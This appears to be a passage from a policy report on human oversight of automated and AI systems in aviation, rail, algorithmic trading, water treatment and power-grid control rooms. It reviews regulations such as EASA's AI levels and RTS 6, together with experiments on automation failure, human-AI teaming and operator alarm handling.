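Level 2A covers two very different forms of oversight. Under approval before action, the pilot may choose a course of action and leave the system to carry it out. Under supervision with override, the system may decide to continue a landing while the pilot can still break it off. If the pilot is distracted, the system does nothing in the first case but lands the aircraft in the second. EASA describes the pilot's authority as full in both, so an airline can't tell from the level alone how attentive its pilots need to be.

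The boundary between Levels 1B and 2A is also unclear. EASA writes in one passage that the user carries out all actions at Level 1, but in another that a Level 1 system may sometimes act automatically. A tool that carries out a person's decision could therefore fit either level. EASA tells applicants to assume the higher level when in doubt, which should settle most cases.

EASA classifies each system by the most it can do, and the level stays the same throughout operation. If a product usually gives advice but can take over during one phase of flight, that phase determines its level. This makes it harder for a supplier to get a lower classification by describing only typical use.

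Aviation engineers separately assign software an assurance level, which is stricter the more serious the consequences of failure would be. In the 2024 paper, EASA said it would initially refuse AI trained on labelled examples at the two strictest levels for aircraft software, and would accept AI that finds patterns in unlabelled data only at one of the least strict levels. A recommendation tool can therefore be at Level 1 for authority and still be too critical for approval.

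### What the proposed aviation rules would require

Most of the AI Act does not apply directly to aircraft, so EASA is writing aviation's version of the Act's requirements. Its proposal NPA 2025-07, published on 10 November 2025, contains what EASA calls detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness, written in response to the part of the Act that includes human oversight. It covers Levels 1 and 2. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would add these specifications to the regulations for each branch of aviation. EASA's September 2026 list of its recent work did not include the second proposal, and the first is not yet binding.

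EASA's 2024 concept paper, written to anticipate such requirements, indicates how the demands would increase with each level. At Level 1, the user makes the decision and needs to know how the system reached its result, in suitable detail and in time to use it. At Level 2A, the supplier must also fix in advance which tasks the system performs, and the user must be able to monitor and override them. At Level 2B, tasks can move between the user and the system during operation, so the two need to communicate and work from a shared picture of the situation.

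EASA illustrates Level 2B with an aircraft's descent. The AI system controls speed, using the throttles and airbrakes, while the pilot controls the aircraft's attitude and trim. They don't work on the same task at the same time, although they can swap tasks later. This keeps them from working against each other, but the pilot must always know which of them controls the throttles.

The 2025 proposal does not cover Level 3. EASA (2026) explores that level in a proposed new issue of the concept paper, which addresses operations where the user is remote or absent and was open for comment until 12 August. EASA considers existing accountability arrangements adequate for Levels 1 and 2, but expects the transfer of authority at Level 3 to need separate treatment.

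In a paper for a September conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) warns that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". It suggests that authorities ask applicants whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. It also proposes that an AI tool used by an approved aviation organisation may need no formal qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output, but should need it if a safety-related activity relies on the output without that check.

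EASA's test is better than the European Commission's reasoning about outage warnings, in which having a human decision-maker helps to take the tool out of scope. An operator who glances at a recommendation and accepts it has not independently verified it. Under EASA's test, the company would have to show that the check was complete or treat the tool as something its staff rely on. The test's weakness is that full verification takes time.

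### Controllers and their supervisors

Air traffic control divides oversight between people working on different time scales. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe planning that begins months or years before a flight, adjustments in the last days and hours, and then control of the flight itself. People are ultimately responsible for safety throughout. Software that balances traffic with controllers' workload can make recommendations up to seven days ahead, which gives staff ample time to review them, while a controller who has to keep two aircraft apart may have two minutes.

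An air traffic controller gives instructions to the aircraft in one block of airspace, called a sector. A supervisor decides how many sectors to open and who works in each. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists conflict detection and traffic flow management among the expected uses of AI, so AI could advise both the controller and the supervisor.

In air traffic control, one person's decision about an AI tool can affect how well another person oversees a second tool. Suppose one tool forecasts that 40 flights will enter a sector in the next hour, when the controller can safely handle 35, and recommends splitting the sector in two. The supervisor has time to check the forecast and approve or reject the split. A second tool recommends a new heading for an aircraft in that sector. Only the controller can judge this in time, because the supervisor is not following each flight.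 If the supervisor rejects the split, the controller has more aircraft to handle and less time to check each heading.

Dividing the work can also leave nobody watching for a pattern of errors. Gaube and colleagues tried out a template for documenting oversight in four fields, including hiring and air traffic control. In hiring, it exposed a risk that responsibility would become diffuse between two designated overseers. Something similar could happen in a control room if controllers assume that the supervisor monitors the heading tool's overall accuracy, while the supervisor relies on controllers to report its mistakes.

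EU licensing rules cover only part of this arrangement. Under Regulation (EU) 2015/340, controllers need a licence with an endorsement for their unit, valid for at most three years. The unit must also set a limit of no more than 90 days on breaks from the job. This protects against loss of skill better than a certificate that depends only on training. The regulation has special endorsements for instructors and assessors but none for supervisors, although their staffing decisions can determine whether controllers have time for oversight.

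In the last seconds before a possible collision, equipment on board issues advice to climb or descend. EU rules of the air require pilots to follow this advice even if it contradicts the controller, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once the pilots report the advice, the controller must not try to change their flight path until they report that the conflict is over. Regulators have decided in advance which source pilots should trust, because there is no time to compare them. The pilots still move the controls on most aircraft, but they have very little discretion.

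### How a train can run without a driver

The international standard IEC 62290 defines five grades of automation for urban railways, based on which tasks belong to staff and which to the technical system.

| Grade | Who drives | What people on the train do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A driver, by sight | Everything, without automatic protection |
| 1 | A driver, with automatic protection | Accelerate, brake and watch the track |
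| 2 | The train, between stations | A driver in the cab watches the track and can stop the train |
| 3 | The train, with no driver in the cab | An attendant helps passengers and deals with emergencies |
| 4 | The train | Nothing, since it can run without staff on board |

From grade 1 upwards, automatic train protection limits what the driver or driving software can do. It calculates the highest speed from which a train can stop before the next danger point, and applies the brakes if the train exceeds it. If the driving software accelerates when it should slow down, the protection system intervenes whatever the cause. This is a mature example of limits set in advance, and it makes a fault in the driving software more likely to cause a delay than a collision.

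Train protection systems normally track the positions of other trains, but they may not detect a person who has fallen on the track. A metro train travelling at 72 km/h and braking at one metre per second squared needs 20 seconds and 200 metres to stop. If a person falls 100 metres ahead, neither a driver nor a control centre can stop the train in time at that rate. Unattended lines therefore use fences, tunnels and platform-edge doors to keep people off the track. Some have sensors that detect an intrusion and stop approaching trains.

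IEC 62267, the safety standard for driverless and unattended urban trains, applies to lines with an "exclusive guideway", meaning track that other traffic does not share. Removing the driver is acceptable there partly because engineers have removed much of what the driver used to watch for. That reasoning is much weaker for an ordinary main line with level crossings, animals and trespassers. A train on such a line would need cameras and other sensors to recognise obstacles. Machine learning is most useful in these conditions, where a safety case based on a closed track is least relevant. The EU's technical specifications for main-line signalling, as revised in 2023, cover automatic driving with a driver in the cab but not unattended trains.

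Once a train has stopped, control-centre staff can view cameras, speak to passengers and send someone to it. Many metros let a train continue to the next station after a passenger raises an alarm, to avoid a stop in a smoke-filled tunnel. If trains run every two minutes, one that stops for ten minutes can also hold up five behind it, each with passengers who may try to leave. Staff who can easily supervise 30 moving trains may struggle to manage six stopped ones.

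The grades describe only how trains run, so they also leave out software that decides the order and route of trains. Dispatchers still do much of this work, and Leyli-abadi and colleagues list Swiss Federal Railways' Rail Control System, which monitors traffic and offers routing options, among the tools that support them. Software could reschedule trains on a railway with a driver in every cab, and an unattended grade 4 metro could still have dispatchers approve every timetable change.

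EU law regulates the competence of train drivers more closely than that of control-centre staff. Drivers on main lines must hold a licence and a certificate for the routes and trains they work with. When a company runs trains without drivers, it no longer has that licensed role and relies on its own safety management system to train control-centre staff. This can work well, but the most important skill becomes handling rare failures, which staff rarely practise unless the company runs exercises.

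### Trading at speeds too fast for approval

Algorithmic trading is the clearest case of people controlling a process too fast for them to approve. Software may send, change and cancel hundreds of orders in the time a trader takes to read one. In the EU, investment firms that trade this way must follow Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589, usually called RTS 6, which has applied since January 2018.

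RTS 6 combines limits set in advance with real-time supervision and a way to stop trading. Before an order reaches the market, automatic controls must check its price, value and volume, and limit how many messages the firm sends. After a strategy has executed a set number of times, the system must switch itself off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. People can authorise a blocked order, but only for a specific trade in exceptional circumstances, and the risk management function must verify the decision.

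While the firm is trading, both the trader in charge of the algorithm and an independent risk control function must monitor it in real time. Article 16 requires the monitoring system to generate alerts within five seconds of the relevant event. The person's response has no fixed deadline but must follow "as soon as possible". RTS 6 is unusual in limiting detection time, the first term in the time test. The rules for grid operators, PER-003 and TOP-001, set no such limit for detecting a faulty AI recommendation.

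An illustrative calculation shows why the alert cannot be the main protection. Suppose a faulty algorithm sends 100 orders a second, each worth €50,000 and just within the limit for a single order:

| Moment | Orders sent | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| The strategy reaches a limit of 300 executions, after 3 seconds | 300 | €15 million |
| The latest permitted alert appears, after 5 seconds | 500 | €25 million |
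| A trader responds 20 seconds later | 2,500 | €125 million |

If each order counts as one execution, the automatic limit takes effect before the alert is due. A trader who responds 20 seconds after the alert is fast for a human, but would allow more than eight times as much trading as the automatic limit. The possible loss therefore depends mostly on the limits the firm chooses. RTS 6 does not set a single limit for all firms, because a sensible limit for a large bank might ruin a small one.

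Article 12 requires a "kill functionality", which lets the firm immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at every trading venue it uses. The firm must also know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client produced each order, so that it can stop one source without stopping the others. Compliance staff must have access to this function or be in constant direct contact with someone who does.

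The kill function cannot undo completed trades. If half of the €25 million in orders had already gone through when somebody used it, the firm would still own €12.5 million of securities whose price could fall. Cancelling every order could also remove those meant to offset an earlier position. If many firms withdraw suddenly, prices across the market can become less stable. RTS 6 therefore refers to an "orderly withdrawal" where necessary, and a companion regulation requires trading venues to have their own kill functions. Venues must also be able to halt trading after a large price movement.

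RTS 6 applies to algorithms whether or not they use machine learning. A firm must test its algorithms before deployment, review material changes and assess its systems every year. This process may be hard to apply to software that retrains itself daily, because someone has to decide whether each new version is a material change. EASA's 2024 paper avoids this problem by covering only models that stay fixed after approval.

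RTS 6 has less formal staff requirements than aviation rules do, and it does not create a licence for the person watching the alerts. Firms need enough people with the skills and authority to manage the technology, and compliance staff need at least a general understanding of how the algorithms work. RTS 6 applies to software that trades with little or no human intervention, so it would generally not cover a program that recommends trades for a person to enter, even if that person almost always accepts the recommendations.

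### Water treatment and distribution

Water companies automate pumps, valves and chemical dosing, and many plants are unstaffed for part of the day. The main US rules on human oversight concern operators' qualifications. Under 1999 guidelines from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), states should require certified operators for community water systems and some others, such as schools with their own supply. Anyone whose decisions about treatment or system integrity affect public health must hold a certificate, and a certified operator must be "available" on every shift.

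An operator can be available without being present, so a plant may run unattended with an operator on call. The guidelines also refer to "operating personnel" who make decisions. If software chooses the chlorine dose, no person has made that decision, and the guidelines do not specify what the operator must know about the software. NERC's rules for grid operators have the same gap.

*Recommended Standards for Water Works*, a design guide by public health and environmental engineers from ten US states and Ontario, gives more detailed advice on unattended plants. For automated plants that treat surface water, it recommends alarms on all critical functions and automatic shutdown after any major alarm. The plant must not restart itself afterwards. Staff must also be able to test the alarms and operate every treatment function by hand. The guide has legal force only where a state adopts it.

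The ban on automatic restart divides authority sensibly. A machine can stop the plant quickly without establishing the cause, but a person has to find out what went wrong before restarting it. Nuclear rules also require a separate, deliberate step to return to normal operation. Stopping a water plant is usually safe for as long as storage lasts. If a reservoir holds 6,000 cubic metres of treated water and customers use 1,000 an hour, the operator has six hours before it runs out. A large fire or a burst main would shorten this, and if pressure falls too far, contaminated groundwater can enter the pipes.

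US drinking water rules also set time limits for some measurements. The disinfectant level in treated surface water entering the network must not stay below 0.2 milligrams per litre for more than four hours. Larger systems must measure this continuously, but if the instrument fails, they can take samples by hand every four hours for up to five working days. These limits leave time for a person to correct a wrong dose if the instrument works. Many contaminants are harder to detect, and a longer time to harm doesn't help an operator who has no sign of a problem. A standard laboratory test for bacteria, for example, takes about a day, and customers may have drunk the water by then.

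The EU's 2020 Drinking Water Directive is broader, requiring risk assessments from the water source to the tap and plans for rapid corrective action. Large waterworks must continuously measure the cloudiness of filtered water to check that treatment is working. The directive does not create an EU-wide certificate for operators.

None of these water rules addresses AI. Neither the US guidelines nor the EU directive requires a company to test AI dosing software with its operators, tell them when the software is likely to fail, or give them a set time to override it. The EU AI Act's oversight duty will apply to water systems only where they meet its conditions for high-risk use. US law requires water companies serving more than 3,300 people to assess risks to their automated systems. A company could meet that requirement by securing its dosing software against attackers without checking whether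 an operator would notice a wrong dose.

### The four sectors compared

| | Aviation | Rail | Finance | Water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Form of oversight** | Approval or supervision at EASA Levels 1 and 2; rules for Level 3 still to come | From a driver in full control to limits set in advance with a control centre | Limits set in advance, real-time supervision, kill function | Automatic control with an operator present or on call; a person restarts the plant after a major alarm |
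| **Timing** | Days for traffic planning, minutes for a controller, seconds on board | Seconds for braking, minutes for recovery | Automatic checks before each order; alerts within five seconds | Often hours, but some contamination takes a day to detect |
| **Safe state** | None in flight; holding gains time | Usually a stopped train, except in some tunnels and fires | No open orders, although completed trades remain | Usually shutdown, while storage and pressure last |
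| **Competence** | Licensed pilots and controllers; no separate EU endorsement for supervisors | Licensed main-line drivers; company training for control-centre staff | Skilled staff and a general understanding in compliance; no licence for monitoring | Certified operators in the United States; no EU-wide certificate |
| **Treatment of AI** | Specific rules proposed | Not part of the automation grades | Covered as algorithmic trading, whatever the technique | Not addressed in water rules |

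Differences in how the sectors work explain much of this table. An aircraft cannot stop in flight, so aviation needs people qualified to take over immediately, and EASA pays close attention to who has authority at each moment. A metro can stop and can keep most hazards off its track, which makes a driver less necessary. A trading firm has to act faster than any person can, but all its orders pass through software that can block them. Its losses are also mainly financial, and a venue can sometimes cancel an obviously mistaken trade. Water companies store water, and many are too small to staff a plant all night, so an on-call operator is practical.

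Trading firms have a five-second deadline for alerts, but water companies have no comparable deadline for an AI system that changes a chemical dose. The physical process does not explain this difference. People have more time to respond in water than in finance, but an unnoticed error can make thousands of customers ill. A useful alert rule for water would have to depend on what instruments can detect and how quickly the water reaches the first customer. A five-second deadline would achieve little if the only reliable test takes a day.

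## Experiments with operators and simulated systems

Most control room rules rely on a trained person to notice a machine's mistake and correct it in time. Researchers can test whether people manage this by giving them an automated aid, making it fail and recording what they do. Most of these experiments have tested students on simplified tasks, but one study of working operators in a nuclear control room simulator contradicts the student results.

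### What happens when automation fails

More automation usually helps while it works, but people may cope less well when it stops. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because taller trees have further to fall.

Onnasch led a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. One system counted as more automated than another if it did more of the work within a stage (gathering information, analysing it, deciding or acting) or also covered a later stage. Few of the experiments reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the results and correlated them with the degree of automation. The correlation is +1 if an outcome always rises with automation, −1 if it always falls, and 0 if it has no consistent direction.

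| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

These figures show the direction of the effect but not its practical size. A correlation of −0.34 could mean that people took two seconds longer to recover or that they lost control altogether.

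The trade-off looked sharper in six experiments where the more automated system chose actions as well as analysing information. On the grid, this is the difference between a program that lists overloads and one that recommends which substation to split. The correlation was +0.68 with routine performance and −0.90 with performance after a breakdown. But only two of the six experiments appear to have measured performance after a breakdown, so the second figure is weak evidence.

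A "breakdown" here meant that the automation stopped and participants had to do the task by hand. That is easier to notice than a tool that keeps giving plausible but wrong advice. The researchers counted errors as signs of poor awareness, such as following bad advice or missing an event that the automation had not flagged. Automation bias produces these errors, but the results for awareness were mixed. Five experiments found that awareness fell with more automation, four found no effect and two found that it improved.

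Students took part in 14 of the 18 experiments. Three used experts, in simulations of drone control, air traffic control and flying. The trade-off looked much the same with experts, although three experiments are too few to rule out a difference. The researchers have since accepted that the lack of real operators in complex settings was a drawback.

### Whether a person and an AI do better together

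A company deciding whether to add human approval to an AI system needs to know whether the two together outperform either alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. To make the results comparable, the researchers expressed each difference in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary.

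People working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone. But they did 0.23 standard deviations worse (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better. The first comparison is the relevant one for a grid company that won't let software open breakers by itself, because it is only choosing whether to give its operators the tool. The second matters to a company that could let the software act alone and is deciding whether an operator must approve each action.

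The outcome depended heavily on who was better at the task. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination fell 0.54 behind it. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one experiment, in which the AI was 73% accurate both times:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
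| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

They hypothesize that this is because people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

Participants scored lower on hotel reviews than the 73% they would have scored by accepting every output. They overruled the AI more often when it was right than when it was wrong, like the operator in the earlier override calculation who rejected too many correct outputs. Automation bias can't explain this loss, and training that warns only against accepting too much could make it worse.

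Explaining the AI's output and showing how confident the AI was, two common design remedies, made no significant difference. This is discouraging for tools that explain their advice, such as GridOptions, but it is not decisive. Nearly 98% of the variation between results reflected real differences between studies rather than chance, so the average is a poor guide to any one control room.

The experiments also provide little evidence about other ways of dividing the work. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. Their average gain was 0.22, but it was far from statistically significant. The measures of accuracy generally gave wrong actions and wrong rejections equal weight, although the two are rarely equally serious in a control room.

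Research on driving has also produced conflicting results. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) is a meta-analysis of studies on cars that a driver has to supervise. Some earlier studies found that partial automation left drivers with an unsuitable mental workload, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving. Some also found that drivers looked away from the road much more often when the system was on. A supervisor in a control room has a similar job, but usually has colleagues nearby and more than a few seconds to react.

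### Grid operators in a simulated control room

The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, has a simulated grid control room where utilities can send operators for training. *Operator Training and Human Factors in the EIOC* (Fallon, 2026) describes sessions with operators from four utilities. During each simulation, a trainer asked questions at three levels, about what had changed, what state the grid was in, and what would happen next. One question was how the settings of a remedial action scheme would change as the day went on. The trainer then rated each answer from 1 to 5 for situation awareness.

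The ratings missed much of what the operators were thinking. The operators moved quickly from describing the grid to planning what to do and considering what might interfere. One said he could restore supply on his own, but that a line from a neighbouring company would make it quicker. A test that measures only whether an operator understands the screen would miss this kind of judgement, which the operator would also need to reject an AI recommendation and find a better option.

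Operators had trouble managing alarms, and rotating between workstations made it harder. Fallon suggests uniform terminology and help files linked to each alarm. An AI tool that adds its own warnings in different words would make the problem worse.

The sessions did not compare operators with and without an AI aid, so they can't establish how AI affects awareness. The trainer who ran the sessions also rated the answers, which could have biased the ratings.

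PNNL's current project is a 12-hour course in critical thinking. The researchers plan to record which displays an operator opens after an event such as the loss of a generator, and compare her steps with an ideal sequence:

content accuracy = matching steps / (matching + extra + missing steps)

Suppose the ideal response uses six displays. The operator opens five, including four of those six, so she has one extra step and two missing ones. Her content accuracy is 4 / 7, or 57%. A second score measures the share of matching steps she took in the right order, so if three of the four were in order, she would score 75%. Both measures depend on there being one best route, so an experienced operator who went straight to the right display could lose marks for skipping the others.

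The laboratory is also developing lessons on AI for operators. In one exercise, operators study training examples that a model classified correctly and incorrectly, to learn where it tends to fail. Researchers would still need to test experimentally whether the lessons help operators catch errors during a busy shift.

#### Training with false data

An earlier PNNL exercise, from about 2006, came closer to testing oversight. Operators worked a shift in the simulator while instruments malfunctioned or hackers sent false signals, then received security training and worked a second shift. According to Spokane Journal of Business' *Tri-Cities lab believes its pilot-like mock scenarios could help avoid blackouts*, they solved problems faster and were better at finding new courses of action on the second shift, although responses varied widely. Kentucky Living's *New Tricks For Training Grid Watchdogs*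 reports that experienced operators from the Bonneville Power Administration, a federal transmission company, tested the simulations and found them realistic.

This is encouraging, because false data can also mislead an AI tool. However, neither account describes a comparison group that repeated the shift without training. The operators may have improved partly through practice, and by the second shift they knew to expect false data, a warning they would not have had in a real control room.

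### Nuclear crews and the disputed trade-off

Nuclear researchers have more experience of testing licensed operators than researchers in most other sectors. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) lists a series of simulator studies, most of them done at the Halden laboratory in Norway, that began in 1997 and covered trust, automated procedures and teamwork. In one study, a handheld device's effect on how well people understood the plant depended on their role in the crew, a difference that a single average for all operators would have hidden.

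Jamieson and Skraaning's later study, *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), tested the lumberjack effect directly. Expert operators performed realistic control tasks in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole control room and the plant's behaviour. The researchers did not find the trade-off between routine performance and performance after failure.

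Wickens and colleagues reply that the study found no effect from the degree of automation but was not a proper test of the trade-off. This objection is reasonable in principle, because if extra automation didn't help the crews during normal running, they may not have relied on it, and losing it would then have little effect on their performance. Licensed crews are also hard to recruit, and a small study can easily miss a moderate effect.

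Jamieson and Skraaning argue more broadly that simple and complex systems differ in kind, so researchers can't scale up results from a student's computer task to a power station. A better experiment wouldn't fully answer this argument. They prefer to study complex workplaces first and draw design principles from what they observe. This approach suits the grid quite well, because operators there share work, consult colleagues and know their own network. But principles drawn from one plant may not hold in another, and it would take many such studies to find out.

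The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has drawn on experiments with licensed operators at Halden, a database of training scenarios, and laboratory studies of novices, and it regards each source as having strengths and weaknesses. Researchers can recruit enough novices to detect small effects, but studies of licensed operators, who are far fewer, give much better evidence of what would happen in a control room.

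### Air traffic controllers and familiar advice

Operators may judge a recommendation partly by how closely it resembles what they would have done. MAHALO, a European research project, tested this in simulations where air traffic controllers had to keep aircraft apart. The 34 participants (Hilburn, Cocchioni and Bonelli) came from Italy and Sweden (SESAR Joint Undertaking).

Each simulation had two phases, according to CORDIS, the EU's research database. The researchers first recorded how controllers resolved conflicts and trained the AI on the recordings. In the main experiment, the AI's advice matched the controller's own style, matched the group's average style, or was optimised without regard to style. The researchers also varied how much the display showed about the reasons for the advice, from a simple line showing the new course to a diagram with a written explanation.

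The controllers' performance and their acceptance of the advice both depended on how closely it matched their style. Acceptance rates are therefore a poor measure of a tool's quality. For example, a controller who usually resolves a conflict by turning the slower aircraft might prefer a personalised tool that recommends the same turn to an optimised tool that recommends that the other aircraft climb. She may prefer the turn because it is safer or just because it is familiar.

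*Transparent and Personalised AI Support in Air Traffic Control*, a paper on the same project, describes four kinds of AI system, based on whether the system matches the controller's strategy and whether it explains itself. A system that does both is "perfect", and one that does neither is "stupid". These labels equate a familiar recommendation with "the right thing", which is risky. If the controller habitually leaves too little margin in a strong wind, a tool trained on her decisions may recommend doing the same. Her approval would then add very little, because she would be making the same mistake as the tool.

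Advice that differs from a controller's own plan could be a better check, but only if she has time to consider it. CORDIS lists acceptance, agreement, workload and general feedback among the outcomes. These better indicate whether controllers would use the tool than whether they would catch dangerous advice.

### An alarm budget for grid software

Experiments without people can test the software's part in oversight, such as whether it alerts an operator at the right time. The French grid operator RTE and several research partners ran a competition on this in 2021. Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021) report in *Learning to run a power network with trust* that about 100 participants entered. Participants wrote software agents to run a simulated grid and to warn a human operator when an agent's confidence in its actions was low.

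Each agent faced 24 one-week scenarios, divided into five-minute steps. It could switch lines, rearrange substations and change the output of power stations. An automatic opponent disconnected a line about once a day. Lines also disconnected automatically if they stayed overloaded for too long, for example 15 minutes. The agent failed a scenario if any customers lost power.

The organisers modelled the operator's attention as a budget of at most three units. Each alarm used one unit, and the budget recovered by 1.5 units a day. An agent could therefore send three alarms in quick succession, but then had to wait 16 hours before sending another. This is far stricter than the earlier staffing example, in which one operator could handle up to five overloads an hour. Neither figure comes from measurements of real operators. The budget is also the same on a quiet night as in a storm, when a person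 might well put other work aside.

#### How the scoring worked

An alarm was valid if the agent sent it between 60 and 10 minutes before a failure, with 35 minutes as the ideal. Later than that, the organisers judged, an operator would not have time to study the problem. The agent also had to name one of three regions where the trouble would start. The rules gave:

- 100 points if the agent avoided failure
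- 100 × (1 − |35 − minutes of warning| / 25) points if it failed after a valid alarm, multiplied by 0.67 if it named the wrong region
- −200 points if it failed without a valid alarm

The alarm score counted for 30% of the total and the cost of running the grid for 70%. The penalty gave agents a strong reason to warn, while the limited budget discouraged constant warnings.

The two best agents each ran the grid successfully in 16 of the 24 scenarios. The winner sent valid alarms before five of its eight failures and the runner-up before four of its eight, a difference too small to mean much. In most of the other failures, the alarm came too late because the grid collapsed soon after the opponent disconnected an important line.

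The agents were worse at identifying where the trouble would start. The published scores don't exactly match the printed formula, but they fit a version in which points fall with the square of the timing error. If that version was used, only one of the nine valid alarms named the right region. An operator with 20 minutes to act could have spent several of them looking at the wrong part of the grid.

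Marot and colleagues also found that a more capable agent was harder to build a good alarm for. They gave the same simple alarm rules to an agent that never acted and to one that searched for remedies by simulation:

| Alarm rule | Valid alarms from the agent that did nothing | Valid alarms from the agent that sought remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Warn if a line is out and another is overloaded | 14 of 24 | 10 of 24 |
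| Also warn if the loss of one more line would cause a serious overload | 21 of 24 | 13 of 24 |

The passive agent failed for obvious reasons, which the rules could detect. The active agent solved the easy problems itself, used up its alarms on problems it then fixed, and failed in less predictable ways. Bainbridge described the same difficulty for people, who are left with whatever the machine can't handle. Better software may therefore give an operator fewer useful warnings, unless it also gets better at detecting its own limits.

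The competition showed that software can learn to use alarms sparingly. The organisers wanted to study trust between people and software, but no operator received any of these alarms, so the competition did not measure whether a person would understand an alarm, believe it or find a remedy in the time left.

### RAND's model of a grid full of AI

RAND, an American research organisation, has studied what might happen if many companies on one grid adopted AI. In *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025) found that performance could decline as AI spread. The result has limited relevance to control rooms because the model's "operators" are power generators and companies that buy electricity for groups of customers.

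Each simulated company chooses how much electricity to produce or use. It tries to maximise its own payoff, but all of them pay a penalty if total production and consumption don't match. A company chooses action *a* with probability

P(a) = exp(T × u(a)) / Σ exp(T × u(a′))

where u(a) is the payoff from that action, the sum covers every action the company can consider, and a higher T makes it more likely to choose the best one. Companies usually make good choices under this rule but occasionally make bad ones.

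The researchers gave some companies an advantage meant to represent AI, and tested four such advantages one at a time: considering more options, acting more often, suffering fewer communication failures, and choosing the best option more reliably. The number of companies with AI ranged from one of each type to 12 of each. For every combination, they ran 50 simulations of 1,000 steps each.

The grid's performance slipped only because companies using AI had a wider choice of options. With a few such companies, the grid approached its best possible result. As their number grew, more simulations drifted towards a much worse state and did not recover. A company without AI could make only small changes, so its mistakes were small and others could compensate. A company with AI could choose any level of output, including a badly wrong one. For example, a generator limited to changes of 5 MW can unbalance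 the grid by only 5 MW at a time, but one that can jump by 200 MW can unbalance it by 40 times as much.

The model is therefore better evidence about freedom of action than about AI. In the version it was based on, every company could consider every option. When Tapia and colleagues tried to reproduce that version, with no distinction between companies with and without AI, many simulations reached the same poor state. The team also couldn't fully match the original results.

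When AI companies were also limited to small changes, the grid settled into a stable state. These strict limits prevented the worst outcome but gave up most of the benefit. Compared with the best possible result, the grid lost only about a fifth as much welfare as in the poor state, but roughly 60 times as much as in the simulations with only a few unrestricted AI companies.

A popular account by RAND says that operators without AI struggled to make sense of the AI's unexpected moves. The model does not simulate anyone interpreting those moves, and the working paper describes the companies without AI as a buffer that slowed the swings. The working paper also recommends human oversight, but the model includes no overseer. The model's results more directly support limits set in advance, such as a cap on how far software may change a power station's output in one step.

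The model also leaves out overloaded lines and cascading failures, which are the main dangers in a control room. RAND released the study as a working paper to invite informal peer review, and the researchers call for tests with other algorithms before anyone draws firm conclusions.

### Which findings carry over between sectors

Weaker recovery after automation fails is the finding most likely to apply across sectors. It appeared in laboratory simulations of several jobs, including flying and process control, though the nuclear study is a serious exception. It still makes sense for designers in any sector to plan for it. Doing so may mean paying for some unnecessary training, but if the effect is real and designers ignore it, operators may be unable to take over when they have to.

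People also misjudge when to rely on automation in many tasks, but the direction of the error varies. Automation bias makes them accept too much, while the participants who judged hotel reviews rejected too much. A grid company could find out which error its operators make by mixing known good and bad recommendations into simulator sessions and counting both kinds of mistake. Measuring only how often operators catch bad advice is not enough, because someone who rejected everything would score 100%.

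The effect of an operator's expertise depends on how it compares with the AI's. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference between types of participant, but a large one depending on whether people or the AI were better at the task. An experienced operator may therefore improve on a new tool's advice for her own network but make it worse for one she barely knows. Marot, Rozier and colleagues (2020), in *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators*, note that an operator can take months to learn a different part of the system. They add that novices can concentrate so hard on a problem that they miss new information, while experts can become overconfident and overlook what is unusual.

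Alarm rates will probably also need to be measured locally. The competition's winning agent sent about 0.6 alarms a day, but a tool that reported every predicted overload might send dozens. The rate that operators can handle will depend on how long each alarm takes to check and what else they have to do.

Time pressure matters at least as much in practice, but neither of the two large meta-analyses tested whether it explained their results. The case for overseeing fast and slow tasks differently therefore rests mainly on engineering calculations of the time available. These calculations are strong evidence that nobody can approve a response lasting half a second, but much weaker evidence about whether an operator with 15 minutes will use that time well.

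#### Rare failures in short sessions

Most of the failures that oversight is meant to catch are too rare to appear in an experiment by chance. If a tool gives one dangerously wrong recommendation in every 1,000, an operator who sees 20 recommendations in a session has a 98% chance of seeing no dangerous ones. Researchers therefore insert failures deliberately, which makes them far more common than they are at work. Only the first failure can truly surprise a participant, because after that the participant knows that the tool can fail.

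This makes it hard to show that people are reliable. If 30 operators each face one unexpected failure and all catch it, the true rate of missed failures could still be almost 10%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 operators with no misses, more than many grid companies employ in their control rooms.

An experimental session of a few hours can't reproduce years of reliable service, during which operators may gradually stop checking and lose skills they no longer use. To measure that loss of skill directly, researchers would have to follow the same operators for years, and the supplier would probably update the software several times during the study. Operators in an experiment also know that someone is watching them and that no town will lose power if they are wrong.

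## Deployed systems and the people who run them

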